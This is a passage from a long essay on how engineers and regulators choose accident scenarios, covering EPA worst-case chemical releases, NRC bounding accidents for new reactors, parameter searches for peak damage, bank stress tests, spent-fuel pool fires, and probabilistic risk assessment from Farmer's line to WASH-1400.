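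The owner must also report a five-year history of accidental releases that caused deaths, injuries or significant damage on the site, or harm or evacuations beyond it, and is supposed to consult that history when choosing the alternative release. The EPA thus uses the worst case as a screen and relies on past accidents and more likely ones for much of the practical planning. An emergency service that prepared only for the loss of a tank's whole contents might never practise for smaller releases, such as a leak from a split hose.

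The circles can mislead readers about how many people a single accident would harm. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, and other campaign groups count over 177 million Americans living in at least one worst-case zone. That is a fair count of the people some worst case could reach, but the gas from one release drifts with the wind and usually covers a narrow part of the circle.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 24 February, would change the agency's 2024 amendments to the rule. The worst-case calculation is much older than those amendments. According to Mondaq's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026), the 2024 version is the current rule, although many of its significant requirements don't start until 2027. The comment period on the proposal had closed by 7 August, and the law firm Spencer Fane, in its summary *EPA Proposes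 Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule later in the year.

### Bounding accidents for new reactors

Designers of small new reactors may benefit most from this method because they have little operating experience to draw on. The NRC has recently given applicants more scope to use it. Its Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for commercial reactors, received final approval on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants must consider risk explicitly but can use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method or both.

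*Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), the NRC's proposal for a separate Part 57, describes the bounding option in much more detail. An applicant would have to show that an accident would give no member of the public more than 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation in the United States. The applicant would assume that barriers around the fuel are damaged, a single safety component fails, the weather is unfavourable, and the most exposed person takes no protective action. Within those limits, the applicant could choose between two accidents.

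For a "maximum hypothetical accident", the applicant assumes a severe release that is consistent with physical laws, however improbable, and doesn't need a detailed risk assessment. For a "maximum credible accident", the applicant may drop assumptions that are physically unrealistic or excessively cautious, but has to justify this with further analysis. The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could therefore end up with different site boundaries. The owner who chose the hypothetical accident would probably need more land and have to treat more components as safety equipment, while the other would pay for more analysis. The hypothetical accident could easily be the cheaper option for a company with a very simple reactor and a large site.

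As well as relying on the bounding accident, the NRC proposes to limit each reactor to 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) attributes this figure to experience with earlier reactor reviews. The large reactors that the agency used for comparison hold from about 70 to more than 150 tonnes. The limit is a sensible precaution because the method's weak point is the claim that no accident could be worse than the one the applicant analysed. If a worse one did happen, a reactor with less fuel would produce less decay heat and have less material to release, which would limit the harm.

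The president's order behind Part 57 set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for a final rule. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order, so Part 57 was apparently still a proposal then.

### Can any worst case be made worse?

Critics of worst cases argue that there is no natural place to stop. A scenario in which one whole tank leaks can be made worse by adding a second tank, and worse again by having both leak during a school sports day. This problem was an issue in American environmental law for about a decade.

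Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 rules for these studies required a worst-case analysis if an agency wanted to proceed without important information that it couldn't get at a reasonable cost. The agency also had to indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was.

Courts enforced this requirement. In 1983, one federal appeals court required an analysis of a supertanker losing its entire cargo in Galveston Bay, where a company wanted to build an oil port. Another required a federal land agency to consider that its herbicides might cause cancer, although the agency believed they were safe. Agencies complained that anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. The Council agreed and withdrew the requirement in 1986. After that, agencies had to consider catastrophic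 effects even if they were unlikely, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it wasn't based on pure conjecture.

In a 1989 case about a proposed ski resort's effect on mule deer in Washington State, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the underlying law had never required a worst-case analysis. It also held that the Council had good reason to drop the requirement because it drew attention to speculative harms. The 1986 approach remained in later versions of the rules until the Council withdrew the rules entirely in 2025.

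Some hazards have a natural limit. A tanker can't spill more oil than it carries, so the worst case for Galveston Bay was fairly manageable to construct. No comparable quantity limits what might happen to a herd of deer, or what an AI system with access to tools might do. Even physical limits depend partly on convention. The EPA's worst case is the release of everything in one vessel, but a fire could spread to the next one. The EPA's rule avoids endless argument by fixing the class of accidents in advance. Site owners who pass the test have shown that they can cope with accidents in that class.

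The philosopher Gregor Betz found an ambiguity behind such disputes in *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), which he wrote largely with climate forecasts in mind. The "worst possible outcome" may mean the worst that someone has shown to be possible, or the worst that nobody has yet ruled out. An assessor who knows very little gets a mild worst case on the first reading, because she has established few possibilities, and a terrible one on the second, because she can exclude almost nothing.

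Betz recommends keeping the two groups apart, so that a decision-maker sees which outcomes researchers have shown to be possible and which they have merely failed to refute. He concedes that this makes the decision harder, because the usual rule of preparing for the worst needs a single list of possibilities. The 1978 requirement leaned towards including any outcome that had not been refuted, and the Council's later demand for credible evidence moved it towards including only those shown to be possible. The two approaches give nearly the same list for the chlorine tank, which is why a worst case works so well there. They differ most for a new technology, so the assessor should say which one she is using.

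### When the assumptions don't fit together

Another objection is that combining severe assumptions may describe an accident that could never happen. For example, the EPA's rule normally requires the owner of a toxic liquid, which evaporates faster when it is warm, to use the highest temperature of the past three years. The owner also has to assume the very stable air of a clear, calm night. But the hottest moment in three years almost always comes on a sunny afternoon, when the air is unstable.

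Stacking severe assumptions also produces a larger margin than anyone has chosen. If an assessor makes five independent assumptions, each so severe that reality would be worse only 5% of the time, the chance that reality would be worse than all five at once is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. That margin requires extra land or concrete. The NRC says that its traditional bounding analyses may impose unnecessary constraints on advanced reactors.

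Defenders can answer that a bounding scenario, like the load used to design a wall, only has to be severe enough. They are right when making any input more severe always increases the damage, whatever the other inputs are. But some inputs have opposing effects. A hotter fire may release more poison but also lift the smoke over the neighbours' heads. A slower wind makes a cloud more concentrated but gives people further away longer to leave. In such cases the worst combination may lie in the middle of the range, and an assessor who sets every input to its extreme would miss it.

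A mild assumption among the severe ones is even more dangerous. In the generalized accident of 1960, half the core's iodine escapes, which could hardly happen without extensive melting, yet the containment building around the reactor stays intact. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explained why it thought flying metal wouldn't pierce the building, but didn't discuss what molten fuel might do to it. Goumri reports that designers and regulators knew a molten core could damage the containment but largely didn't calculate the effect. Experiments in the mid-1960s indicated that cladding hotter than about 1,205°C could react with water so violently that the core would melt and no containment would hold it.

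## The case for searching for the parameter that drives peak damage

Damage often grows with the size of the first failure, but many safety systems respond faster to large failures, so a medium-sized one may do the most damage. Engineers who construct a worst case usually begin with the largest pipe or the fullest tank, and those who replay incidents tend to begin with the worst one on record. Both approaches assume that larger failures do more damage, and neither will reliably find a worst case of medium size. An assessor with a hazard model can instead calculate the damage across the whole range of inputs and see where it peaks.

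### A leak that is worst in the middle

Suppose an invented reactor leaks s tonnes of water a minute while a pump replaces 1 tonne a minute. Once the pressure has dropped far enough, an emergency tank opens and the loss stops. A large leak lowers the pressure quickly, so the tank opens after 60/s² minutes. The water lost by then is the net rate of loss multiplied by the time:

water lost = (s − 1) × 60/s² = 60(s − 1)/s² tonnes

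Losing more than 12 tonnes damages the core.

| Leak (tonnes a minute) | Minutes until the tank opens | Tonnes lost, pump at full flow | Tonnes lost, pump at half flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 1.2 (largest on record) | 41.7 | 8.3 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| 10 (largest pipe) | 0.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

With the pump at full flow, any leak between about 1.4 and 3.6 tonnes a minute damages the core, but an assessor who studied only the largest leak on record and a break of the largest pipe would conclude that the core is safe. The reactor loses 8.3 tonnes of water in the recorded leak, because the pump replaces most of it, and 5.4 tonnes after the pipe break, because the tank opens within 36 seconds. A leak of 2 tonnes a minute is too big for the pump and too small to open the tank quickly, so the reactor loses 15 tonnes. The damaging range starts only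 15% above the largest leak on record.

The choice of scenario also affects what the owner repairs. Suppose the pump is worn and delivers only half its flow. For the largest pipe, the loss rises from 5.4 to 5.7 tonnes, so the owner may decide that the pump hardly matters. But the peak loss across all leak sizes doubles from 15 to 30 tonnes, and it now occurs at a leak of 1 tonne a minute, which causes no loss when the pump works properly. For a leak of s and a pump flow of p, both in tonnes a minute, the loss is 60(s − p)/s² tonnes. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives a worst leak of s = 2p and a peak loss of 15/p tonnes. The pump's flow therefore drives the peak damage, but an owner who tests only the largest pipe would miss this.

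### Which input matters most

The simplest way to rank the inputs is to change them one at a time and hold the rest at their usual values. With ten inputs, and one high and one low value for each, this takes 21 runs of the hazard model, compared with 59,049 for every combination of high, low and usual values. The result is easy to follow, but the method goes wrong when inputs interact. If the assessor starts from the largest pipe, reducing the leak to 1 tonne a minute lowers the loss from 5.4 tonnes to zero, and halving the pump's flow raises it to 5.7 tonnes. Doing both raises it to 30 tonnes, which the assessor would not expect from either result.

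Variance-based methods allow for interaction. The assessor gives every input a probability distribution, varies them all together over many runs, and works out how much of the spread in the results comes from each. The usual measure is the Sobol index, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the damage and Xᵢ is one input. The numerator measures how much the damage, averaged over all the other inputs, varies as Xᵢ changes. An index of 0.9 means that Xᵢ by itself accounts for 90% of the variance in damage.

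Sobol indices explain the spread, which may have little to do with the peak. Suppose that leaks of 1.2, 2 and 10 tonnes a minute are equally likely, and that the pump is at half flow 1% of the time. The leak size then accounts for 91% of the variance, the pump for 5%, and their interaction for 4%. An assessor who dropped the pump from the study because it explained so little would put the greatest loss at 15 tonnes, when it is 29. A rare condition adds little to the variance even if it is disastrous. The indices are a good guide to which uncertainties are worth measuring better, but someone who wants to know how bad an accident can get has to look for the maximum directly.

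Searching for the parameter that drives peak damage is easy if the hazard model runs quickly, since a computer can try a fine grid of values or start an optimiser from many different points. An optimiser started from only one point may stop at a minor peak. Engineers estimate the highest tsunami at a site by varying the properties of the earthquake, and testers of AI systems have begun to automate similar searches.

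A carmaker may sell one basic vehicle in many variants, and analysing the hazards of each is expensive. Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020), in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, propose analysing only the variant with the greatest potential for harm. One of their scenarios is a fault that sends full engine power to the wheels in a tight, slippery bend. They calculate how far the forces on the tyres exceed the available grip, and look for the combination of vehicle parameters that makes the excess largest. They have to do this separately for the front and rear wheels, and again for the same fault on a straight road with normal grip, because the worst variant may differ between situations. They also warn that a worst-case approach doesn't guarantee complete verification.

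### The search for the hottest fuel

Reactor engineers face a real version of the leak problem. They calculate how hot the fuel cladding gets after pipe breaks of different sizes to find which size produces the highest temperature. A large break empties the cooling circuit quickly, but it also lowers the pressure, so emergency tanks and low-pressure pumps can soon push water in. After a smaller break, the pressure may stay too high for them to do so.

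*Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (2026) is a conference paper from the engineering firm Tractebel and the Université libre de Bruxelles about breaks of 3 to 8 inches in a generic 1,000-megawatt pressurised-water reactor. Yu, Zhang and Labeau varied 46 inputs together and ran the calculation 59 times for each of three combinations of working emergency pumps.

The number 59 comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. The chance that all 59 random runs miss the worst 5% of outcomes is

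0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

The engineer can therefore be about 95% confident that the hottest of the 59 runs is at least as hot as 95% of all possible outcomes. This bound is useful, but the remaining 5% of outcomes could still be much hotter.

Yu and his co-authors set the limit for the cladding at 600°C, half the usual figure, because their program divides the core too coarsely to capture local hot spots. If at least one high-pressure pump worked, the temperature stayed well below this limit. If only the two low-pressure pumps worked, which Yu and his co-authors expect in 0.12% of such accidents, the temperature exceeded the limit in 5 of the 59 runs.

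They then used those 59 runs to look for what they call the "most penalizing" scenario. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict the temperature from the inputs. For each input, they plotted the predicted temperature averaged over the other inputs. The predicted temperature was highest at the smallest break, 3 inches, and fell as the break grew. They then set each of the five most influential inputs to the value where its plot peaked and ran the reactor calculation again. The cladding passed 1,000°C, the highest temperature the simulation could handle.

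The result supports the case for searching, because an analyst who assumed the largest break in the range was the worst would have been wrong. The study is weak as a search for the maximum, though. The five worst values come from five separate plots, so a worse combination could exist that none of the plots would show. Fifty-nine runs are also few for learning how 46 inputs interact. And the worst break was the smallest in the range, so a 2.5-inch break might have been worse still.

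Yu and colleagues call the probability of their worst case negligible. They put it at 3.78 in 100,000, assuming that the break has happened and only the low-pressure pumps work. They got this figure by multiplying the estimated chances of the five input values as though the values were independent. But any exact combination of five values is improbable, even an ordinary one. A plant owner needs to know the total chance of exceeding the limit, whatever the combination. That chance is about one in six under the same conditions, according to Yu and colleagues' own weighted calculation. The overall risk is low mainly because the high-pressure pumps rarely fail.

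### The worst loss within a plausible range

Like a constructed worst case, a search needs limits. A bank would lose most if all its borrowers defaulted on the same morning, but its managers can't do much with that information. International banking rules therefore call for stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in bad conditions, to be plausible as well as severe.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, made this precise. They measure how far a scenario lies from normal conditions by its Mahalanobis distance:

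Maha(r) = √((r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ))

Here r lists the values of the risk factors, such as economic growth, interest rates and exchange rates, and μ lists their averages. Cov is the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. With only one factor, the distance is the number of standard deviations between its value and its average.

With several factors, the distance also depends on their correlations. Suppose two share prices have a correlation of 0.8. If both fall by two standard deviations, the distance is 2.1. If one falls by two and the other rises by two, it is 6.3, because shares that usually move together have moved apart. The bank picks a limit k and searches every scenario with Maha(r) ≤ k for the one with the lowest expected profit. Raising k gives more severe but less plausible scenarios.

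Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Macro Stress Testing and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios*, had already tried the method on 100 loans of €10,000 each, made in Swiss francs to Austrian borrowers. The bank would normally expect a profit of €16,000. A standard stress test uses a scenario picked by hand, in this case a 20% fall in the euro against the franc, which gave an expected loss of €53,337 with riskier borrowers. The search found an equally plausible scenario with an expected loss of €68,023, which is 28% higher. With safer borrowers, the gap was 39%.

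The direction of the worst move also depended on how far the search went. For the safer borrowers, the worst scenario within a distance of 4 was a rise in the euro, which reduced the profit to €13,859 because the bank earned its margin in francs. Within a distance of 6, it was a fall in the euro so steep that many borrowers couldn't repay, leaving the bank with an expected loss of €135,203. Managers who stopped at 4 would have thought a rise in the euro was their main danger and might have insured against that instead of a steep fall.

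Like the owner of the leaking reactor, the bank wants to know which input to work on. Breuer and colleagues take the worst scenario, return every factor but one to its average, and calculate how much of the loss remains. For the riskier borrowers at a limit of 4, the exchange rate alone produced 65% of the loss, while growth and interest rates each produced less than 1%. The remaining third arose only when the factors moved together. The group regards this as the most dangerous case, because a bank that adds up its risks separately will underestimate the total.

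They also argue that the search overcomes the bias towards history, since it includes scenarios that have never happened. This is only partly true, because the averages and correlations come from historical data, which still limit what counts as plausible. The method works best for inputs with long records, such as exchange rates and rainfall, even if the disaster itself has never occurred. It is less suited to a new type of reactor, which has no such records.

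Even with good data, the definition of plausibility affects the maximum loss a search finds. In an example from Breuer and colleagues, two managers study the same bonds, one using 150 risk factors and the other 310. Each searches the region that should contain 95% of outcomes, and the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as high as the first. To avoid this problem, they set the limit on the distance itself.

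### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, the bank fixes the outcome, such as a loss that exhausts its capital, and looks for the most plausible way to get there. The two searches are mirror images:

- worst-loss search: maximise loss(r), subject to Maha(r) ≤ k
- reverse stress test: minimise Maha(r), subject to loss(r) ≥ L

The advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance how implausible a scenario can be. Managers see the most likely route to ruin and can then judge whether it is too likely. For the invented reactor, the equivalent question is which leaks lose more than 12 tonnes. If small leaks are more common than large ones, the most likely dangerous leak is just under 1.4 tonnes a minute. An engineer deciding what to fix would probably learn more from that figure than from the peak at 2 tonnes a minute, because it shows how small a dangerous leak can be.

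A bank that protected itself only against the likeliest ruinous scenario could still be exposed to another that is almost as likely. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) therefore adds two sets of scenarios to the likeliest one. The first contains small variations on it. The second contains every ruinous scenario that is nearly as plausible, including some that may look quite different.

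These searches most need data on extreme events, where data are scarcest. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) uses a result from the mathematics of rare events. If a very large loss has occurred, the inputs were probably close to the most likely combination that could cause it. Deo uses this to extend ordinary observations to more extreme ones. In tests on two simulated financial networks, the method gave realistic stress scenarios even where the comparison methods produced none. It is less clear whether it would do as well outside a simulation, where nobody knows the true distribution.

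### A fire in a spent-fuel pool

For some hazards, the input that matters most is outside the plant. Used reactor fuel spends years cooling in a pool. If the water drains or boils away, the fuel's metal cladding can catch fire and release caesium-137. This isotope has a half-life of 30 years and has kept people from returning to large areas around Chernobyl and Fukushima. Von Hippel and Schoeppner (2016), in *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*, assumed such a release and calculated where past weather would have carried it.

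They began with pool 4 at Fukushima Daiichi, which held 1,331 fuel assemblies in March 2011, including all the fuel from a reactor under maintenance. The cooling had failed, and an explosion had blown the roof and walls off the top of the building. The plant's owner pumped in water but couldn't measure the level and wrongly thought the pool was full. About 600 tonnes of water had also leaked in from the flooded space above the neighboring reactor. They estimated that without that leak, the top half of the fuel would have been out of the water by about 8 April, and a fire would have started.

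If a fire had begun on 9 April, the wind would have carried most of the caesium out to sea. Only 5% would have fallen on Japan, but 1.6 million people would still have had to leave their homes. If the same release had started on 19 March, the wind would have carried the caesium towards Tokyo, and 35 million people would have had to leave, 22 times as many. Von Hippel and Schoeppner present 19 March as close to the worst credible case, and note that a fire could have started that early only if the earthquake had cracked the pool.

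They then modeled a fire at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. They assumed a larger release of 1,600 petabecquerels because American pools hold more fuel than Japanese ones. The actual Fukushima accident released 6 to 20 petabecquerels. (One petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays a second.) They ran the calculation twelve times, using the weather from the first day of each month in 2015. The number of people relocated ranged from 7 million to 41 million, with an average of 18 million.

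The July release displaced the most people, but the October release contaminated the largest area, so an assessor has to decide which kind of damage to maximise before looking for the peak. Without rain, about half of the contaminated area would, on average, have stayed below the relocation threshold.

Twelve dates are enough for a rough average but not for finding the peak. If the dates were random, the chance that all twelve missed the worst 5% of the weather would be 0.95¹², or 54%. The true maximum could be well above 41 million. The search for Japan was more thorough because it traced the plume for every day of March and April.

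These figures assume the authorities relocate people wherever the ground has more than 1 megabecquerel of caesium-137 per square metre, roughly the level Japan used. At 1.5 megabecquerels, the average for Peach Bottom falls from 18 million to about 15 million. NRC staff had estimated an average of only 3.5 million for American pools, and much of the gap seems to come from the choice of relocation threshold rather than from the physics. The EPA recommends relocation if a person who stayed outdoors would receive more than 2 rem in the first year. The staff apparently assumed buildings would block 82% of the radiation, which raises the outdoor limit to 2/0.18, or about 11 rem. Under similar assumptions, von Hippel and Schoeppner get roughly the same contaminated area as the staff. With the stricter threshold, the area is about three times as large.

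The owner of a plant can't choose the weather, but can choose how tightly to pack the pool. The NRC staff found that if a dense-packed pool lost its water slowly, enough hydrogen could build up to blow the building open. Removing the older fuel, about 80% of the total, would keep the hydrogen below the explosive level, so the building would hold back most of the caesium and the release would be about 99% smaller. A search is meant to find thresholds like this one. In the staff's calculations for Peach Bottom, a fire in the full pool displaced an average of 4.1 million people, against about 120,000 for the thinned-out pool.

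### How likely, and how harmful?

The NRC nevertheless decided in 2014 not to make owners store less fuel in their pools. Its staff estimated the chance of a fire at about one in 200,000 per reactor-year. Over the remaining licensed lives of the American reactors, that came to a roughly 1% chance of a fire somewhere in the country, with a range from 0.14% to 6%.

Atomic Insights' *Spent Fuel Pools Protect The Public. Don’t Believe Skeptics* defends the decision. It describes pools about 40 feet deep, with thick concrete walls and a steel liner, and notes that owners have had to plan for cooling them even after losing large parts of a plant. It cites the finding that pool 4 at Fukushima never came close to emptying and that its fuel probably stayed below 100°C. It also quotes the NRC staff's conclusion that moving the fuel sooner would bring only a minor or limited safety benefit.

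The fuel in pool 4 did stay covered, but partly because of an unplanned leak. Von Hippel replied that even a chance of 0.14% to 6% is significant when millions of people could lose their homes, and that the estimate leaves out terrorism. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, his co-author on a later article, added that attackers could create the conditions that are unlikely to arise by accident, and could keep the emergency services away. The objection that a fire is improbable is therefore stronger for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker may be searching for the worst case.

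The economic argument for leaving the pools alone also depended on the staff's assumptions. They valued the benefit at $6.6 million per pool, well below the cost of about $50 million. But they left out damage more than 50 miles away, although they had calculated that 84% of the people displaced by a large release at Peach Bottom would come from beyond that distance. In a sensitivity test that included damage out to 1,000 miles and put a higher value on avoided radiation, the benefit was about $70 million, before any discounting for future years.

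Devanney, who wants nuclear power to be cheap and writes critically about its regulation, accepts most of the calculation. He finds the assumed release conservative, but "not unreasonably so", and thinks the treatment of the weather is state of the art. But he objects to the relocation threshold. He calculates that at 1 megabecquerel per square metre, someone who stood outdoors all day would receive 0.05 millisieverts. That is one-fortieth of the daily dose that safety authorities tolerated before 1950, and most people would receive less because they spend most of their time indoors.

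The EPA based its threshold on the assumption that harm depends on the total dose, however slowly it builds up. In Devanney's own hazard model, the body repairs most of the damage if the dose arrives slowly enough. He gives the example of a child who spends 70 years on land with about half that contamination. The same dose received all at once would raise the child's cancer risk by about 1%, but he estimates that the slow dose would raise it by 0.00007%. If he is right, almost all the harm from a pool fire would come from the evacuation.

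This would change what the 18 million figure measures, but might not change the number. Devanney expects the authorities to follow something like the EPA's rules, so the people would still have to move. He also thinks American owners should pack their pools less densely, which he estimates would cost under 2% of the wholesale price of nuclear power. So the case for changing the one input owners control doesn't depend on settling the dispute over low doses.

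### Inputs that nobody varies

A search covers only the inputs and ranges that someone chose. When the NRC staff studied the pool at Peach Bottom, they considered earthquakes that made it leak. They ruled out slow evaporation because the water would take more than three days to fall to the top of the fuel, and they didn't believe that a plant could remain out of control for so long. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down beside pool 4, and the owner needed more than a month to measure the pool's water level properly. The staff would not have found the slow evaporation scenario by varying the size of the leak more finely.

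The same can happen with the invented reactor. An assessor who varies the leak from 1 to 10 tonnes a minute, and the pump from half to full flow, will find a peak of 30 tonnes and may believe that nothing worse is possible. But suppose that operators misread an instrument and switch the pump off. The water lost is then

s × 60/s² = 60/s tonnes

With the pump shut off, the largest leak on record loses 50 tonnes of water instead of 8.3. The smaller the leak, the longer the emergency tank stays shut and the more water escapes. Even a leak of half a tonne a minute, which is half of what the pump can supply, loses 120 tonnes in four hours. The assessor would have needed a few more runs to include a pump flow of zero, but first someone had to suggest that trained staff might shut off a working pump, as operators have done with cooling water in a real accident.

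## The case for weighing many scenarios by probability

A search can show which leak does the most damage, but not how often to expect it. An owner who can afford only one repair needs both, which probabilistic risk assessment is meant to provide. The classic argument for it comes from Farmer, the British engineer who criticized the word "credible".

### Farmer's line

A regulator that divides accidents into credible and incredible ones may treat two almost equally likely accidents in opposite ways. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million per year. An accident with an annual chance of 1 in 900,000 that would kill 10 people is credible, so the owner must build against it. But the owner may ignore an accident with an annual chance of 1 in 1.1 million that would kill 10,000 people, although its expected death toll is about 800 times as high. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative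 Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, object to the maximum credible accident for the same reason.

Farmer presented his alternative at a symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1967. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, describe how it worked. The assessor estimates how often each accident would happen and how much iodine-131 it would release, then plots the accident as a point on a chart. The point has to lie below a line, and the larger the release, the lower the frequency that the line allows:

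f = f₀ × (C / C₀)^−1.5

Here C is the release in curies, a unit of radioactivity, and f₀ is the frequency allowed for a reference release C₀. Suppose, for illustration, that the line allows a release of 1,000 curies once in 10,000 reactor-years.

| Release of iodine-131 | Allowed frequency | Average release per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 curies | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 0.1 curies |
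| 10,000 curies | 1 in 316,000 reactor-years | 0.03 curies |
| 100,000 curies | 1 in 10 million reactor-years | 0.01 curies |

A release 100 times as large must be 1,000 times as rare. Later British papers used a gentler slope of −1, which requires such a release to be only 100 times as rare. Neither slope follows from physics. Someone who thinks one disaster is worse than 100 small accidents with the same total release will prefer the steeper slope.

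Farmer also proposed that a reactor should cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year, or one per century. He expected only a few accidents at any reactor to lie near the line, and these to cause most of the deaths. The line limits the release rather than the harm, so it is the same for a reactor beside a city and one on an empty coast. Assessors still have to work out the effects at each site. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any individual from a reactor within the line and suggested that it would be negligible.

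This scheme doesn't exclude an accident just because its probability is slightly below some threshold. It also gives the designer more freedom, because he can deal with an accident above the line either by adding a pump to make it less likely or by strengthening the containment to make it less severe.

Somebody still has to decide how high to draw the line. Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed safety criteria and found that they often differed by orders of magnitude, with equally plausible reasons behind them. Farmer therefore only moved the arbitrary judgement to the question of how much risk people should accept, where an outsider can at least see the number and argue for a different one.

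### From a pump failure to a core damage frequency

Severe accidents are too rare for analysts to measure their frequency directly, so they calculate it from the frequencies of smaller, more common failures. A statistician at General Electric proposed this in 1953 for the company's weapons reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, an NRC history of the subject, reports that within eight months the company realised it couldn't get realistic results. It had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, its failure records didn't suit the calculation, and its statisticians and engineers knew little about each other's fields. In the 1960s the nuclear industry adopted a better tool, the fault tree, which engineers had used on the Minuteman missile.

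Today's assessments combine event trees and fault trees. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, defines both kinds of diagram. An event tree shows how events can branch after an initiating event, as at the waterworks. A fault tree traces one failure back to everything that could cause it.

Take an invented reactor in which a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The event tree has two further steps:

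1. High-pressure pumps replace the lost water. If they work, the core is safe.
2. If they fail, the operators can lower the pressure so that other pumps can take over. They don't manage this in time in 1 case out of 10, and the core is damaged.

The analyst needs a fault tree to find out how often the first step fails. There are two high-pressure pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 50, and either is enough. Both draw water through the same valve, which sticks shut 1 time in 1,000. The system therefore fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks:

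1/50 × 1/50 + 1/1,000 = 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014

The frequency of the whole sequence is then

1/1,000 × 0.0014 × 1/10 = 0.00000014 per year, or 1.4 in 10 million

The trees also show the owner what to improve. A third pump would almost eliminate the chance of all the pumps failing, but it would only reduce system failures from 14 in 10,000 to about 10, because the valve causes most of them. A second valve would help much more and would probably be cheaper.

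A level-one assessment stops at core damage, and regulators use this kind most. Level two adds how the containment might fail and what would escape. Level three adds the harm to people and the economy. Applying Farmer's line requires at least a level-two assessment, because core damage frequency doesn't measure how much iodine would escape.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see the revision of WASH-740 that the Atomic Energy Commission was withholding. The Commission refused but promised a new study, which would estimate the probability of accidents as well as the damage. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study with a team of more than 50 people. He warned the Commission beforehand that the results might be very inaccurate, and its technical adviser Stephen Hanauer replied that they might have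 to learn by trying. The team produced a draft in 1974 and the final report, WASH-1400, in October 1975.

The team tried to list every accident sequence that mattered at two reactors. According to Solomon and Nelson, its best estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper value of one in 2,500 at the 95% confidence level. For 100 reactors, these rates equal one meltdown every 200 years and one every 25 years.

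Five reactor cores have been damaged in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation, or one in every 3,000. That rate is more than six times the team's best estimate but does not exceed its upper value. The comparison is rough because some of the five reactors, such as Chernobyl's, had designs that the team never studied.

Bartel reports that the team found meltdowns more likely than experts had assumed, but most of them less harmful. The team also found that the complete rupture of the largest pipe mattered less than designers had thought, though they had spent years preparing for it, and that small breaks mattered much more. Small breaks are more common, and they leave the plant's staff with more to do before the core is safe. The team also identified station blackout, in which a plant loses both grid power and its backup generators, as a major danger. The NRC didn't issue a rule on blackouts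 until 1988.

Human error was another large contributor. In one breakdown by Solomon and Nelson, it accounts for about a third of the core-melt frequency and equipment failures for the rest. But that breakdown totals only 3.5 in a million, far below the best estimate of 50 in a million, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

The ranking of small breaks above large ones is the best evidence for this way of choosing scenarios, because analysts could produce it without waiting for a small break to melt a core. The ranking is also less sensitive to bad data than the total. If every pump fails three times as often as the analyst thinks, the total is wrong, but small breaks may well still rank above large ones.

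### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

The study's executive summary made much bolder claims than the study itself. It compared reactor accidents with hurricanes and air crashes. The Commission's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Rasmussen's team had estimated many of its probabilities from thin data, whereas poker odds can be calculated exactly.

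After complaints in Congress, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Their report, in September 1978, accepted the method, particularly the fault trees. The group thought the study had made reactor safety a more rational subject, worked out the structure of many accident sequences, and shown how to calculate a sequence's risk where data existed. It also agreed that regulators had paid too little attention to small breaks, human errors and transients, which are disturbances such as the loss of a pump.

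The group didn't accept the stated uncertainties, which it considered much too small, or the executive summary. It also found specific faults:

- The team had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The Browns Ferry fire had happened seven months before the final report.
- It had only considered reactors running at full power.
- Its calculation of how the weather spreads a release was of doubtful accuracy.
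- It assumed unrealistically good evacuations, which lowered the number of deaths.

In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically. Newspapers reported this as a rejection of the whole study. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, judged 40 years later that the study had missed no important sequences and that its frequencies were more or less right. He is a risk analyst and was speaking at an NRC event, but he had signed the criticism, so his praise carries some weight.

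### Choosing again, with a cut-off

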